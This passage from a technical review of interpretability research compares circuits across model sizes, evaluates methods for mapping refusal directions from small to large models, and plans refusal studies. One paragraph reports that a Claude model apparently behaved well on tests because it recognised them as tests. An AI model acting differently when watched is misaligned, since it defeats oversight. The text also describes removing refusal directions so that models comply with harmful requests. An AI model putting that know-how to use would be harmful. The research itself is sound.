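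Other circuits differ more between models. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how models represent whether a noun refers to something living. In Llama 3.2 3B, heads passed information from the verb to "by" and then to "the". Gemma 3 4B had only two important heads and did not clearly pass information from "by" to "the". Qwen3 4B showed no clear sequence of this kind.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found different circuits in models of different designs, each with about 1 billion parameters, on tasks that combine simpler ones. It inferred that a circuit from Llama 3 70B would not carry over to Mistral Large, Claude or GPT-4 if the pattern continues at larger sizes, but it did not test this.

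Circuits may recur in larger models because some tasks, such as copying the name that isn't repeated, have few good solutions. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks allow more algorithms and may not show the same consistency across sizes.

### Multi-head and grouped-query attention

The design of the attention heads may also affect how easy a circuit is to find. Each head uses three sets of vectors. A query represents what the current token is looking for, keys represent what the earlier tokens offer, and values contain the information that the head copies. In multi-head attention, every head computes its own queries, keys and values. Head $i$ outputs

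$$\mathrm{Attn}_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_i^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_i,$$

where $d$ is the length of each query and key vector.

In grouped-query attention, each head still has its own queries, but several heads share one set of keys and values:

$$\mathrm{Attn}_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_{\lfloor i/r\rfloor}^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_{\lfloor i/r\rfloor},$$

where $r$ is the number of heads in a group. Qwen2.5 1.5B has 12 query heads and two sets of keys and values per layer, so $r$ is 6. Heads 0 to 5 share the first set, and heads 6 to 11 share the second. Developers use this design because a model has to keep the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory as it writes, and sharing them saves space.

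In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. He disabled heads one after another, starting with the most important, until performance fell by 80%. The tasks were name prediction, continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens, and recalling facts that all three models in a family knew. The table shows how many heads this took.

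| Model | Name prediction | Repeated sequences | Shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that a model's attention design predicts the concentration of a circuit better than the model's size does. If so, large models could be easier to study than researchers expect, because most recent ones share keys and values across attention heads.

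But "one head" means different things in the two families. As the paper's appendix explains, disabling a shared set of keys and values in Qwen disables all six or seven query heads that use it. Qwen2.5 1.5B has 56 such sets, so disabling one removes 1.8% of them. Pythia 1.4B has 384 separate heads, so disabling two removes 0.5%. By this measure, the name circuit is more concentrated in Pythia, and the same is true of the 7-billion-parameter pair. The difference for facts remains after this correction, since 50 heads are 13% of Pythia 1.4B's total.

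Even for facts, the head that Venkatesh found may not belong to a circuit for the task. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important heads for names and for facts are in layer 0 and share keys and values. Everything later in the model depends on layer 0, so disabling part of it could damage many abilities. Venkatesh checked that disabling heads in other layers did little harm, but he doesn't report whether the models could still predict ordinary text after losing the layer 0 heads. Without that check, we can't tell whether the head is the circuit for the task or whether the model needs it for almost everything.

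Another weakness of the name-prediction results is that Pythia 6.9B only weakly preferred the right name. Its average logit difference on Venkatesh's sentences was 0.55, which makes the right name about 1.7 times as likely as the wrong one. In GPT-2 Small, the ratio was about 35. An 80% drop from such a weak preference is a small absolute change, so it isn't surprising that a few heads could cause it.

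#### What six models can separate

Comparing the six models partly separates the effect of attention design from the effect of size, because each family covers a wide range of sizes. The smallest Qwen model needed fewer ablations than the largest Pythia model on every task, so size alone can't explain the gap between the families.

The results can't separate the effect of attention design from other differences between the model families, because every Pythia model uses multi-head attention and every Qwen2.5 model uses grouped-query attention. The families also have different tokenizers, training data and training recipes, and Venkatesh worded the factual prompts differently for each. He acknowledges that a proper test would need matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention. A test that needs less training might start from one trained multi-head model, convert a copy to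 grouped-query attention and give both versions the same further training.

The choice of questions had a large effect too. Venkatesh had to disable 93 heads to disrupt Pythia 6.9B's answers on the 84 facts that all three Pythia models could recall, but only four heads for the 357 facts that Pythia 6.9B could recall. This is another reason to give both models the same list of prompts.

Even within Qwen2.5, the most important head for names was in the last layer of the 0.5-billion-parameter model but in the first layer of the two larger models. Venkatesh calls a similar change in factual recall a phase transition, but results from three models show only that something changed between two of them. The paper's text also gives eight ablations for factual recall in the smallest model, while its table gives one.

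Llama 3.1 uses grouped-query attention at every size, which makes it a better family for this kind of comparison. The groups still differ in size, with four query heads in the 8B model, eight in the 70B and 16 in the 405B. Disabling one group's shared keys and values would therefore disable twice as many query heads in the 70B model as in the 8B. Disabling the output of one query head at a time avoids this problem.

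### How far these tasks are from refusal

Most tasks in the circuit studies have a single correct next word, and models learn them in pretraining. Refusal differs in both respects, so these studies are only indirect evidence about it.

A task with a single correct word allows a clean patching experiment. Swapping "John" for "Mary" changes the right answer and almost nothing else, so any difference in the activations probably matters to the task. Refusal is harder to isolate because a harmful request and its harmless counterpart also differ in meaning, and a model can refuse in many ways. Scoring the first word of the reply helps with the varied wording, but it doesn't remove the other differences between the requests. This may be why Arditi and colleagues found only the rough outlines of a refusal circuit by patching.

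The difference in training is probably more important. Every Pythia model learned from the same text, which made the different sizes unusually likely to develop the same circuit. Refusal depends on post-training, which often differs between sizes. Tigges and colleagues did not study post-training, so they likely found closer agreement between sizes than a researcher should expect for refusal.

All but the smallest models in the Pythia study also ended up about equally good at the tasks. Small and large chat models differ more in how well they recognise harm, so they may not even use the same algorithm.

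A model may have more than one way to refuse. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows that averaging over examples can merge several mechanisms into one apparent circuit. It grouped examples by the mechanism they seemed to use and found that the circuit for one group sometimes failed on another. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit found on sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, but a circuit found on sums of two failed on sums of three. Requests for malware and requests for medical advice could likewise involve different circuits. A researcher comparing refusal across model sizes should therefore trace each category of request separately before averaging. Otherwise, two models with the same mechanisms in different proportions could appear to have different circuits.

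## Predicting the large model's mechanism from the small one

Tracing a circuit in each model takes a lot of compute, most of it for the larger one. Several groups have therefore tried to use results from the small model to predict the large model's important components, or the direction that controls one of its behaviours. Each method first learns a mapping between the two models, which requires running the large one. The mapping is worth learning only if researchers reuse it many times, or if the small model provides something that is hard to measure in the large one.

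### Mapping importance scores

*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* presents a method (DFA) that predicts which attention heads and MLP blocks matter in the larger model. The researcher first scores every head and block in the small model. The scores behind the paper's main results come from a refined form of attribution patching, which averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Llama 3.2 1B has 528 heads and blocks in total, and Llama 3.2 3B has 700.

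Let $s$ be the list of the small model's scores, written as a row. DFA learns a matrix $W$ with one row for each small-model component and one column for each large-model component. Multiplying the two gives a predicted score for every component of the large model, and the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns each score into a mask value between 0 and 1:

$$\hat s = sW, \qquad m = \sigma(\hat s).$$

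To test the prediction, DFA runs the large model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, which has the same structure but different key information. It then blends the two activations of each component $j$:

$$\tilde A_j = m_j A_j^{\text{clean}} + (1 - m_j)\,A_j^{\text{corrupt}}.$$

A mask near 1 restores the clean activation, and a mask near 0 leaves the corrupted one in place. If the masks have picked out the right components, the blended run should make the same predictions as the clean run. Training adjusts $W$ to minimise

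$$\mathcal L = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{blended}}\big) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} m_j,$$

where $n$ is the number of components in the large model. The first term is the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions. The second is the average mask, weighted by $\lambda$. Without it, DFA could get a perfect result by setting every mask to 1, which would select the whole model. Both models' own weights stay fixed, and nobody has to find the large model's circuit beforehand.

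Suppose the small model has two components with scores of 2 and 1, the large model has three components, and at some point in training

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The predicted scores are then 2×2 − 1 = 3, 0 + 1 = 1 and −2 − 1 = −3. If each activation were a single number, the blend might look like this:

| Large-model component | Predicted score | Mask | Clean | Corrupted | Blended |
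|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.95 | 10 | 2 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 4 | 8 | 5.1 |
| 3 | −3 | 0.05 | 6 | 1 | 1.2 |

Say the clean run gives "Mary" a probability of 90% and "John" 10%, and the blended run gives them 80% and 20%. The KL divergence is 0.037. The average mask is 0.58, so with $\lambda$ = 0.05 the loss is 0.037 + 0.029 = 0.066. Suppose component 2 hardly matters for this task. Changing the second column of $W$ to (−1, −1) lowers its mask to 0.05. If the KL divergence rises only to 0.040, the loss falls to 0.057, so training will move $W$ in that direction.

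### Results from Llama 1B to 3B

The paper ranks the large model's components by predicted score, builds circuits from the top few and then gradually more, and measures each circuit's faithfulness. The final score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. A random, untrained $W$ scores 0.25. This probably means that its ranking was useless, because a curve that stays at zero until the circuit includes half the components, then rises in a straight line to 1, has the same area.

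The table compares attribution done directly in the 3B model with DFA's predictions for a task left out of $W$'s training. The two ARC tasks are sets of school science questions.

| Task | Direct attribution | DFA, unseen task |
|---|---|---|
| Name prediction | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Multiple choice | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| ARC, easy | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| ARC, challenge | 0.48 | 0.38 |
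| Average | 0.38 | 0.44 |

DFA's higher average comes from arithmetic, where direct attribution did no better than a random mapping. On the other four tasks, direct attribution averages 0.44 and DFA 0.41. Direct attribution scores only 0.28 even on name prediction, the task with the best-understood circuit. The direct scores are another estimate, often a poor one in this model, and not the upper bound the paper calls them.

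The tasks were also less new to $W$ than "unseen" suggests. When the team tested addition, they had already trained $W$ on subtraction, and vice versa. The same is true of the two ARC sets, which both consist of multiple-choice questions. Only name prediction had no closely related task in training, and DFA scored 0.31 on it.

The team also trained $W$ using only the task most closely related to the tested one. This gave an average of 0.45, which isn't directly comparable to 0.44 because it covers only the four arithmetic and ARC tasks. On those four, the version trained on all the other tasks averages 0.46.

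For this pair of models, the controls support the method. Shuffling the small model's scores among its components lowered the average from 0.44 to 0.30, so the result depends on which small-model components were important. Shuffling the columns of $W$ lowered the average to 0.27. A mapping based only on relative depth scored 0.25 on every task. However, the 1B and 3B models may be unusually easy to map because Meta made both by pruning Llama 3.1 8B.

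Replacing $W$ with a small neural network made the mapping more flexible. The average rose from 0.38 to 0.50 when the team trained and tested the network on the same task, but fell from 0.44 to 0.32 on unseen tasks.

### Larger gaps and other families

| Pair | Direct attribution | DFA, unseen task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B to 3B | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Llama, 1B to 8B | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Llama, 3B to 8B | 0.73 | 0.38 |
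| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.87 | 0.31 |

The Qwen averages leave out addition. In the Llama models, DFA does about as well from 1B to 8B as from 1B to 3B, but direct attribution does much better in the 8B model. The average score for direct attribution in these models rises with size, from 0.31 at 1B to 0.73 at 8B. This undercuts the paper's explanation that DFA sometimes wins because attribution gives cleaner results in smaller models.

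In Qwen2.5, DFA is barely better than a random mapping. The paper reports that DFA recovers 28% of the direct score on multiple choice in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, while a random mapping would recover 23%.

Some of the controls also fail for the harder pairs. With another form of attribution, shuffled scores from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 0.60 on multiple choice in the 3-billion-parameter model, while the best result with the real scores was 0.36. The same happened with name prediction from Llama 1B to 8B, where shuffled scores gave 0.56 and real ones gave 0.43. In these cases $W$ must have learned something about the large model that didn't depend on which small-model components mattered.

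The GPT-2 result is the most discouraging. On name prediction in GPT-2 Medium, direct attribution had a faithfulness score of 1.42 (scores can exceed 1). DFA, starting from GPT-2 Small, scored 0.25, and 0.22 when $W$ was trained on name prediction itself. Merullo and colleagues had already used patching to find the same kinds of heads in both models, so DFA missed a circuit that the models share.

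No target model in these experiments has more than 8 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involves refusal. Even a good prediction would only rank components, without explaining what steps they carry out.

### What it costs to train W

Each training step runs the large model on both prompts, then computes gradients back through it to the masks. That is about as much work as attribution patching on one pair of prompts, and it needs the same access to activations and gradients. The saving comes later. Once $W$ exists, predicting the circuit for a new task takes only attribution in the small model and one multiplication. If training $W$ costs $C_W$, and direct attribution for one task costs $C_L$ in the large model and $C_S$ in the small one, DFA saves work only when the number of new tasks $K$ satisfies

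$$K > \frac{C_W}{C_L - C_S}.$$

For the unseen tasks, the team trained $W$ on about 31,000 to 65,000 examples. At the speed of the H100 benchmark, one pass through 60,000 short examples would take about 4 hours on Llama 3.1 70B, while plain attribution patching on 1,000 pairs would take about 4 minutes. Training $W$ would therefore save time only after about 60 tasks, or about 15 if direct attribution averaged the gradient over five points. Someone who only wants to study refusal would do better to run attribution directly on the large model.

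### Mapping a direction

A refusal direction from Llama 3.1 8B has half as many numbers as the 70B model's residual stream, so it needs translating before anyone can add it to the larger model. The usual method is to run the same text through both models and fit a matrix $A$ and an offset $p$ such that

$$h_{\text{large}} \approx A\,h_{\text{small}} + p.$$

A steering direction is a difference between activations, so the offset cancels:

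$$(A h_1 + p) - (A h_2 + p) = A(h_1 - h_2).$$

The mapped direction is therefore $A r$, which the researcher rescales to a suitable strength.

A probe needs a different calculation, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) explains. A probe with weights $w$ scores an activation as $w^\top h_{\text{small}}$. To use it on the large model, the researcher fits a second map in the opposite direction, $h_{\text{small}} \approx B\,h_{\text{large}} + q$, and substitutes:

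$$w^\top(B\,h_{\text{large}} + q) = (B^\top w)^\top h_{\text{large}} + \text{constant}.$$

So a steering direction is mapped by $A$, while a reading direction is mapped by the transpose of $B$. The two results generally differ, and a researcher who uses one map for both could wrongly conclude that the direction does not transfer.

#### Refusal in Gemma 2

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of map on refusal. They fitted it between Gemma 2 2B and 9B on ten million tokens, using layers at similar relative depths. They compared the mapped refusal direction with the target model's own at a range of steering strengths, and report that the two had the same effect, whether they mapped from the small model to the large one or the reverse.

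The test used only 15 replies at each strength. If the true rate of harmless replies were 50%, a sample of that size could easily show anything from 25% to 75%, so the test could miss a considerable difference between the two directions. Bello and colleagues also used multiple-choice tests of other behaviours, and on most of them the effects of mapped and native directions were highly correlated. Their formula adds the offset $p$ to the mapped direction, although the offset should cancel. Google trained both models using a larger model's predictions, which may have made their activations easier to map.

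Bosco and Srinivasan found that a mapped refusal direction acted much like the target model's own, while a random control did not. Their models all have about 7 or 8 billion parameters, so this is evidence of transfer between architectures but not between sizes.

#### Which text and which layers to use

A successful transfer proves more if the map was fitted on ordinary text than if it was fitted on the harmful and harmless requests that define the refusal direction. A map that fits those requests well will send the small model's average harmful activation to the large model's, and likewise for the harmless averages. The difference between the averages then maps to the large model's own refusal direction almost automatically, so the mapped direction would work even if the models' activations had little else in common.

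Bello and colleagues say this concern applies to another 2025 paper, *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, by Oozeer and colleagues. Oozeer's team fitted its maps on the same data it used to compute the steering directions. It relied mainly on nonlinear maps and had mixed or negative results with linear ones.

Most methods pair each layer of one model with a single layer of the other. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) instead map a weighted mixture of source layers to each target layer, with weights that depend on the prompt. They trained maps for 42 ordered pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using about 1,000 conversations. When they mapped from a smaller model to a larger one, the closest real activation to the mapped one came from the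 same prompt 81% of the time, compared with 69% when they paired single layers by relative depth. The learned weights were usually spread over a band of neighbouring layers, so a single matching layer may not exist. The learned maps also worked better than the simpler ones in a steering test on refusal, but each pair of models needs its own map.

### Directions mapped into full-size models

Two studies have mapped directions into models of 70 billion parameters or more, though neither direction was for refusal in chat.

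The first study, *PRISM* (unrelated to the study of the same name on whether models fake good behaviour), computed a direction associated with harmful tool calls in Llama 3.1 8B and mapped it into the 70B model. The team fitted the map on 1,024 harmless prompts, so it was not tested on the same requests used to fit it. Steering away from the mapped direction cut the share of replies with a harmful call from 48% to 13%. Steering with random directions changed that share by at most 1.6 percentage points.

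That reduction ranged from 12 to 39 points, depending on which of three AI judges scored it. Steering towards the mapped direction increased harmful calls by 27.5 points, but in another control, a direction computed after shuffling the labels increased them by 46.5 points at the same layer and strength. Part of the effect may therefore be unrelated to the difference between harmful and safe calls. The team also intervened at layer 78 of 80, far later than Arditi and colleagues' rule allows.

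The map was crude. The team had too few prompts (1,024) to reliably fit the 34 million numbers in a full matrix, so it first compressed each model's activations to 256 dimensions. This discarded more than half of the direction's squared length. The remainder still changed the 70B model's behaviour, which is a point in favour of mapping.

The second study covers a much larger gap in model size. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) computed a direction in Qwen3 1.7B that makes a model check its reasoning less often, then mapped it into Qwen3 models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters. On 400 mathematics questions, the mapped direction shortened their output by 32%, 30% and 35%, compared with 30% for the original direction in the 1.7B model. Random directions sent through the same maps made the output longer. The direction transferred even though the two largest models are mixtures of experts and the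 source model is not.

Vitenko also allows a like-for-like estimate of how much of a direction's effect is lost in mapping. A simple difference-in-means direction shortened the 8B model's output by 26.7% when computed in that model and by 22.0% when computed in the 1.7B model and mapped to the 8B one. The side effects carried over too, with steering lowering accuracy on competition problems by 7.0 points in the original model and by 3.2 to 5.6 points in the larger ones. The steering strength had to be retuned for each model. Relative to the length of its activations, the 235-billion-parameter model needed twice the strength that the 8B model did.

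### When a mapped direction is worth having

For refusal, mapping a direction from the small model takes more work than finding one directly in the large model. Arditi and colleagues computed their candidate directions from 256 requests and searched even the largest models in about an hour. *PRISM* needed 2,048 prompts to fit and check each map, then more runs of the large model to choose a strength. Using ten million tokens, as Bello and colleagues did, would take far more work with a full-size model. Storing one layer's activations from Llama 3.1 70B for that much text would take 164 GB, compared with 34 MB for the last tokens of 2,048 prompts.

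Mapping a direction from the small model makes more sense when the large model rarely shows the behaviour. In the *PRISM* experiments, Qwen3.5 27B made so few harmful calls that there was little data for computing a direction. Steering with its own direction raised the rate of harmful calls by only 0.9 points, while the direction mapped from the 9-billion-parameter model raised it by 76 points. Llama 3.1 70B provided more examples, and its own direction raised the rate by 76.8 points, compared with 27.5 for the mapped one, although the team applied the model's own direction at twice the strength.

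Mapping a refusal direction from the 8B model to the 70B model can also be a useful test of transfer, even when finding a new direction would take less compute. If the map is fitted on ordinary text and the mapped direction changes refusal about as much as the 70B model's own direction, that is stronger evidence that the two models represent refusal in corresponding ways than finding a working direction in each model separately.

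However, a linear map can't cover everything in the larger model. It can map 4,096-dimensional directions onto at most a 4,096-dimensional part of the 70B model's 8,192-dimensional residual stream, and a map compressed to 256 dimensions covers at most 256 dimensions. If the large model has a way of refusing that the small one lacks, a researcher will have to look for it in the large model.

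## Dividing the study between the laptop and the remote model

A researcher can use the small model to make simpler predictions than a mapped direction, for example that the large model's refusal direction will work best about 60% of the way through its layers. Such a prediction takes almost no effort to make, but it tests transfer only if the researcher writes it down before looking inside the large model.

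### A plan in four stages

1. Debug the code and explore on the small model.
2. Write down predictions for the large model.
3. Test the predictions remotely.
4. Where they fail, explore the large model afresh.

Exploration belongs on the laptop because a researcher may try thirty ideas to find one worth keeping, and testing each one there takes minutes, with no queue. Exploration needs a time limit, though, or the study will never get past the small model. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind recommends a fixed period for open-ended exploration, ideally about two weeks, followed by a search for an objective task that can test the resulting ideas. In a refusal study, it is time to move on from exploration when the direction passes both causal tests on new requests and the control directions have no effect.

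During the laptop work, the researcher can also send the large model about 50 requests and read its replies to check whether it refuses often enough to be worth studying. The replies don't show which layers or directions are involved in refusal, so the researcher can still make predictions about those without having seen the results.

Nanda's team treats a falsifiable prediction as a test of whether a researcher understands something, and uses refusal as an example: if a single direction controls refusal, removing it should make the model comply. Adding numbers makes it clearer when a prediction has failed. For a small model with 24 layers and a large one with 80, the dated record might say:

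- The direction whose removal lowers the refusal score most will come from layers 42 to 58.
- Removing it will lower the refusal rate on harmful requests by at least 50 percentage points, and removing a control direction will lower it by less than 10.
- Adding it will raise the refusal rate on harmless requests by at least 50 points.
- If the large model refuses fewer than half of the harmful requests to begin with, the test doesn't count.

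Some properties of the small model are too unstable to use for predictions about the full-size model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) computed refusal directions for Llama 3.1 8B at three stages of training. The best layer was 11 each time, but the best token position moved from the fourth-last token of the prompt to the second-last and then the last. The effect of the base model's direction also varied. It made the fine-tuned version refuse 85% of inputs, more than in the base model itself, and worked less well in the finished chat model. It is therefore reasonable to predict a layer, but to search all the template's token positions and not assume that the same strength will have the same effect.

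The remote test needs requests that weren't used in the exploration, preferably in two sets. The first is for testing the predictions. The second is for testing ideas that come up while exploring the large model, since a researcher can't fairly test an idea on the same requests that led to it.

When a prediction fails, the researcher can start afresh by reading the large model's replies, scanning every layer and computing separate directions for different kinds of request. Simply widening the range of layers or raising the strength until something works would assume that the small model's account is nearly right. Suppose the best layer is 62 instead of 50. If the directions at the two layers are very similar, the large model probably represents refusal by layer 50 and the intervention merely works better later. If they are nearly perpendicular, the model may use different directions at different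 depths. The researcher can then test the new idea on the laptop, because earlier work on the small model may have missed the same pattern.

### Predicting the layer

If the refusal direction is clearest at layer $\ell_s$ of a small model with $L_s$ layers, the predicted layer in a large model with $L_b$ layers is

$$\ell_b = \frac{\ell_s}{L_s}\,L_b.$$

Layer 15 of 24 has a relative depth of 0.625, which predicts layer 50 of 80. Searching a tenth of the depth on either side covers layers 42 to 58, or 17 layers instead of 80. Raj's definition of relative depth gives layer 52 instead, so the record should include the formula used.

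Arditi and colleagues chose layer 15 for Qwen 1.8B, but the prediction fails for Qwen 72B, where they chose layer 62.

In the other model families, a range of the same relative width includes the chosen layer for Llama 3, Yi and Gemma, but not for Llama 2. Three successes out of five is weak evidence that relative depth transfers. The selection rule excludes the last fifth of the network, so 17 layers are about 27% of those eligible. Five randomly placed ranges of that relative size would include the chosen layer at least three times with a probability of about one in eight.

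Testing more small Qwen models wouldn't have helped. The chosen layers in the 7B and 14B versions predict roughly layers 43 and 46 of the 72B model. These two predictions and the one from the 1.8B version fall within eight layers of one another, and all three are at least 12 layers too early. A researcher could easily have taken their agreement as a reason to search an even narrower range.

To succeed for all five families, the range would have to extend 17.5% of the model's depth on either side. In an 80-layer model, the range would cover 29 layers, nearly half of those eligible, so success would mean little.

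#### Why one full sweep is still necessary

A narrow search can't reveal that the prediction was wrong. Suppose removing the direction lowers the refusal score by 3 at layer 58 and by 9 at layer 62. If the search stops at layer 58, that layer will look best, and the prediction will seem correct because the intervention does reduce refusal. The researcher will also underestimate the effect and might conclude that refusal directions matter less in large models. A best layer at the edge of the range is a warning sign, but a search of layers 42 to 58 wouldn't show a separate peak at layer 25.

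The full sweep is also quick, taking Arditi and colleagues about an hour for their largest models, so a narrow search would have saved them at most about 45 minutes. The prediction is more useful for deciding where to run slower experiments. Patching every attention head in 17 layers of Llama 3.1 70B takes 1,088 passes per batch, compared with 5,120 for all 80 layers. If the sweep shows a peak outside the predicted range, those experiments should cover it too.

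### What each result permits the researcher to claim

The table assumes a full sweep of the large model and a direction that already works in the small one.

| Result in the large model | What the researcher can claim |
|---|---|
| The best layer is in the predicted range, and removing and adding the direction both work | Both models have a refusal direction, at a similar relative depth |
| Both tests work, but the best layer is outside the range | Both models have a refusal direction, but its depth does not transfer |
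| Both tests work about equally well across most layers | Both models have a refusal direction, and the test says little about depth |
| Removing the direction works, but adding it does not | The large model's refusals depend on the direction, but adding it at this strength does not cause refusal |
| Adding the direction works, but removing it does not | The direction can cause refusal, but the large model can also refuse without it |
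| Neither test works, but adding a direction for an unrelated concept changes the output as expected | This procedure found no single refusal direction, though another procedure might |
| Neither test works, and the unrelated direction does nothing either | Nothing about refusal, because the code may be faulty |
| Control directions work as well as the refusal direction | Nothing specific to refusal |
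| The large model refuses too few harmful requests | Nothing, because the prediction was untestable |

Even the best of these results doesn't show that the two models refuse by the same steps or with the same heads. Showing that would require testing predictions about the steps themselves, like the one confirmed when Llama 3 70B answered "beer" in Prakash and colleagues' experiment on beliefs.

### Working mainly small or going to full size early

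Working mainly on the laptop allows many more experiments, which matters because most ideas are wrong. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and now thinks progress was slow because it measured how accurately they reconstructed activations instead of whether they helped with a real task. The experience taught the team the value of quick feedback. It supports frequent objective tests, which are easier to run on a small model, although the team does not argue for small models as such.

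A laptop also gives the researcher full control. Nobody else updates the software halfway through the study, and the researcher can retrain the model. Finding out why a model refuses requires training several versions that differ in one respect, and few groups can do that with 70 billion parameters. Small-model studies are also easier to replicate. Leung checked the main finding about refusal on an 8 GB graphics card. So few people can repeat a study of Llama 3.1 405B that an error in one could go unnoticed for years.

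A small model may not have the behaviour being studied. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that matter most today, which often involve large models, complex environments and long written reasoning. Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The method was simple, since the direction came from a single pair of prompts, but it required a model that recognised tests often enough for the subtraction to make a difference.

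Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* that the most valuable knowledge in AI systems will be what humans don't yet know, and that researchers need access to the systems' internal computations to extract it. In March 2025, they observed that interpretability work on reasoning models was concentrating on DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI gave no access to the internals of its models, which they considered better. They want the US government to fund NDIF and develop a standard that lets outsiders run experiments inside companies' systems while the parameters stay secret.

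All four authors have a stake in the field. David Bau directs NDIF, for example, and two others co-founded Goodfire and Transluce. Their claim that only Chinese reasoning models were open enough to study is out of date, since NDIF now offers OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. But that model is small enough for a well-equipped laptop, so their complaint about access to the best models still applies. Mid-sized models are only a partial substitute, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues noted that Yi-34B and Qwen 2 72B, though capable for their size, performed worse than Llama 3.1 405B.

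Habits formed on small models can also mislead researchers. Someone used to finding one attention head responsible for a behaviour might look for a single head in a 70-billion-parameter model, where dozens may contribute. Researchers also tend to drop questions about anything a small model can't do.

The case for starting with a small model is stronger for ordinary refusal, because even a model with 1.8 billion parameters refuses and has a working refusal direction, and checking the result on a large model takes little time. Evaluation awareness and introspection are better suited to a full-size model, though researchers could compromise by training the behaviour into a smaller open model, for instance with synthetic documents, as Nanda's team suggests. They would then know exactly what the training added, but the trained behaviour may not work the same way as one that arose without it.

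#### Facts that would change the choice

A short trial shows whether the small model has the behaviour at all, which is the most important thing to find out. If it doesn't, time spent on its internals is mostly wasted. Such time is also mostly wasted when the question is about a particular larger model. Someone who wants to know why Llama 3.1 70B refuses a certain medical question can debug the code on the 8B model but should look for the answer in the 70B model.

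The division also depends on access to the large model. If a remote allocation ends in six weeks, the researcher should run the large model early and save its activations, even before knowing exactly what to look for. A colleague can hold those files until the researcher has written the predictions down, so that the data can't influence them. If the study needs dozens of retrained models, most of the work has to be done on the small model.

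If the first few predictions hold for a pair of models, the researcher can rely on the small model for more of the remaining questions. If most of them fail, it is better to stop predicting and study the large model directly.

### How a mixed study goes wrong

#### Different chat templates or system prompts

Two models from the same family often share a tokenizer and a template. If they do, a request should produce the same token IDs on the laptop and the server, and the first mismatch shows where the formats diverge. For other pairs, the researcher can turn the tokens back into text and read both versions.

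An unnoticed difference in the system prompt can look like a difference between the models. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B, then tested each under 12 system prompts. Across these prompts, Llama answered an average of 30.0% of harmful requests, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, while Qwen answered an average of 76.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Someone who tested only Qwen could have concluded that the system prompt hardly matters.

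#### Different precision

Rounding mostly affects requests with a refusal score close to zero, where the model is about as likely to refuse as to answer. If the laptop and the server can run the same model, the researcher can list the requests that one copy refuses and the other answers, then compare their scores. If most of the scores are close to zero, rounding is the likely cause. If the two copies' scores are far from zero in opposite directions, the cause is more likely to be the template or a bug.

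#### A small model that refuses at random

A small model may refuse some harmful requests and answer others for no consistent reason. The direction between its activations on harmful and harmless requests can still look stable, because it reflects the content of the requests as well as whether the model refuses. A better check uses only harmful requests. If slightly rewording a request changes whether the model refuses, and a probe can't predict from the activations which new requests the model will refuse, the small model has no consistent decision to compare with the large model's.

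A model can also refuse consistently, but for reasons other than safety. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* studies how Qwen3 1.7B declines factual questions it can't answer, and distinguishes this from refusal on safety grounds. The ten output tokens most strongly associated with the direction for declining were all forms of the word "as", which the model usually uses to start such a reply. The list of refusal tokens that Arditi and colleagues used for earlier Qwen models also includes "As", from "As an AI". A first-token score based on that list could therefore count one of these replies as a safety refusal, an error that reading the replies would reveal.

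#### A changed server version

The usual signs are a saved tensor with a new shape, or different activations for a prompt that hasn't changed. In *Batch Dimension Inconsistency Between Local and Remote Execution*, David Bau reported that NNsight 0.5.13 gave different shapes for the same two-token prompt. The activations were 1 × 2 × 4,096 on the local machine and 2 × 4,096 on NDIF. Code that selects the last token with `[:, -1]` would still run on the remote version, but it would return one number for each token instead of the last token's 4,096 numbers. One line of code catches this:

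```python
assert h_large.shape == (n_prompts, 8192)
```

The software changes quickly. NDIF's *Releases* (2026) lists versions 0.5.14 and 0.5.15 five days apart in January 2026, and NNsight had reached 0.8.4 by late November. Version 0.5.16 began sending experiments as source code, which lets the laptop and the server run different versions of Python (NDIF, 2026). This prevents some failures but makes a version mismatch easier to overlook.

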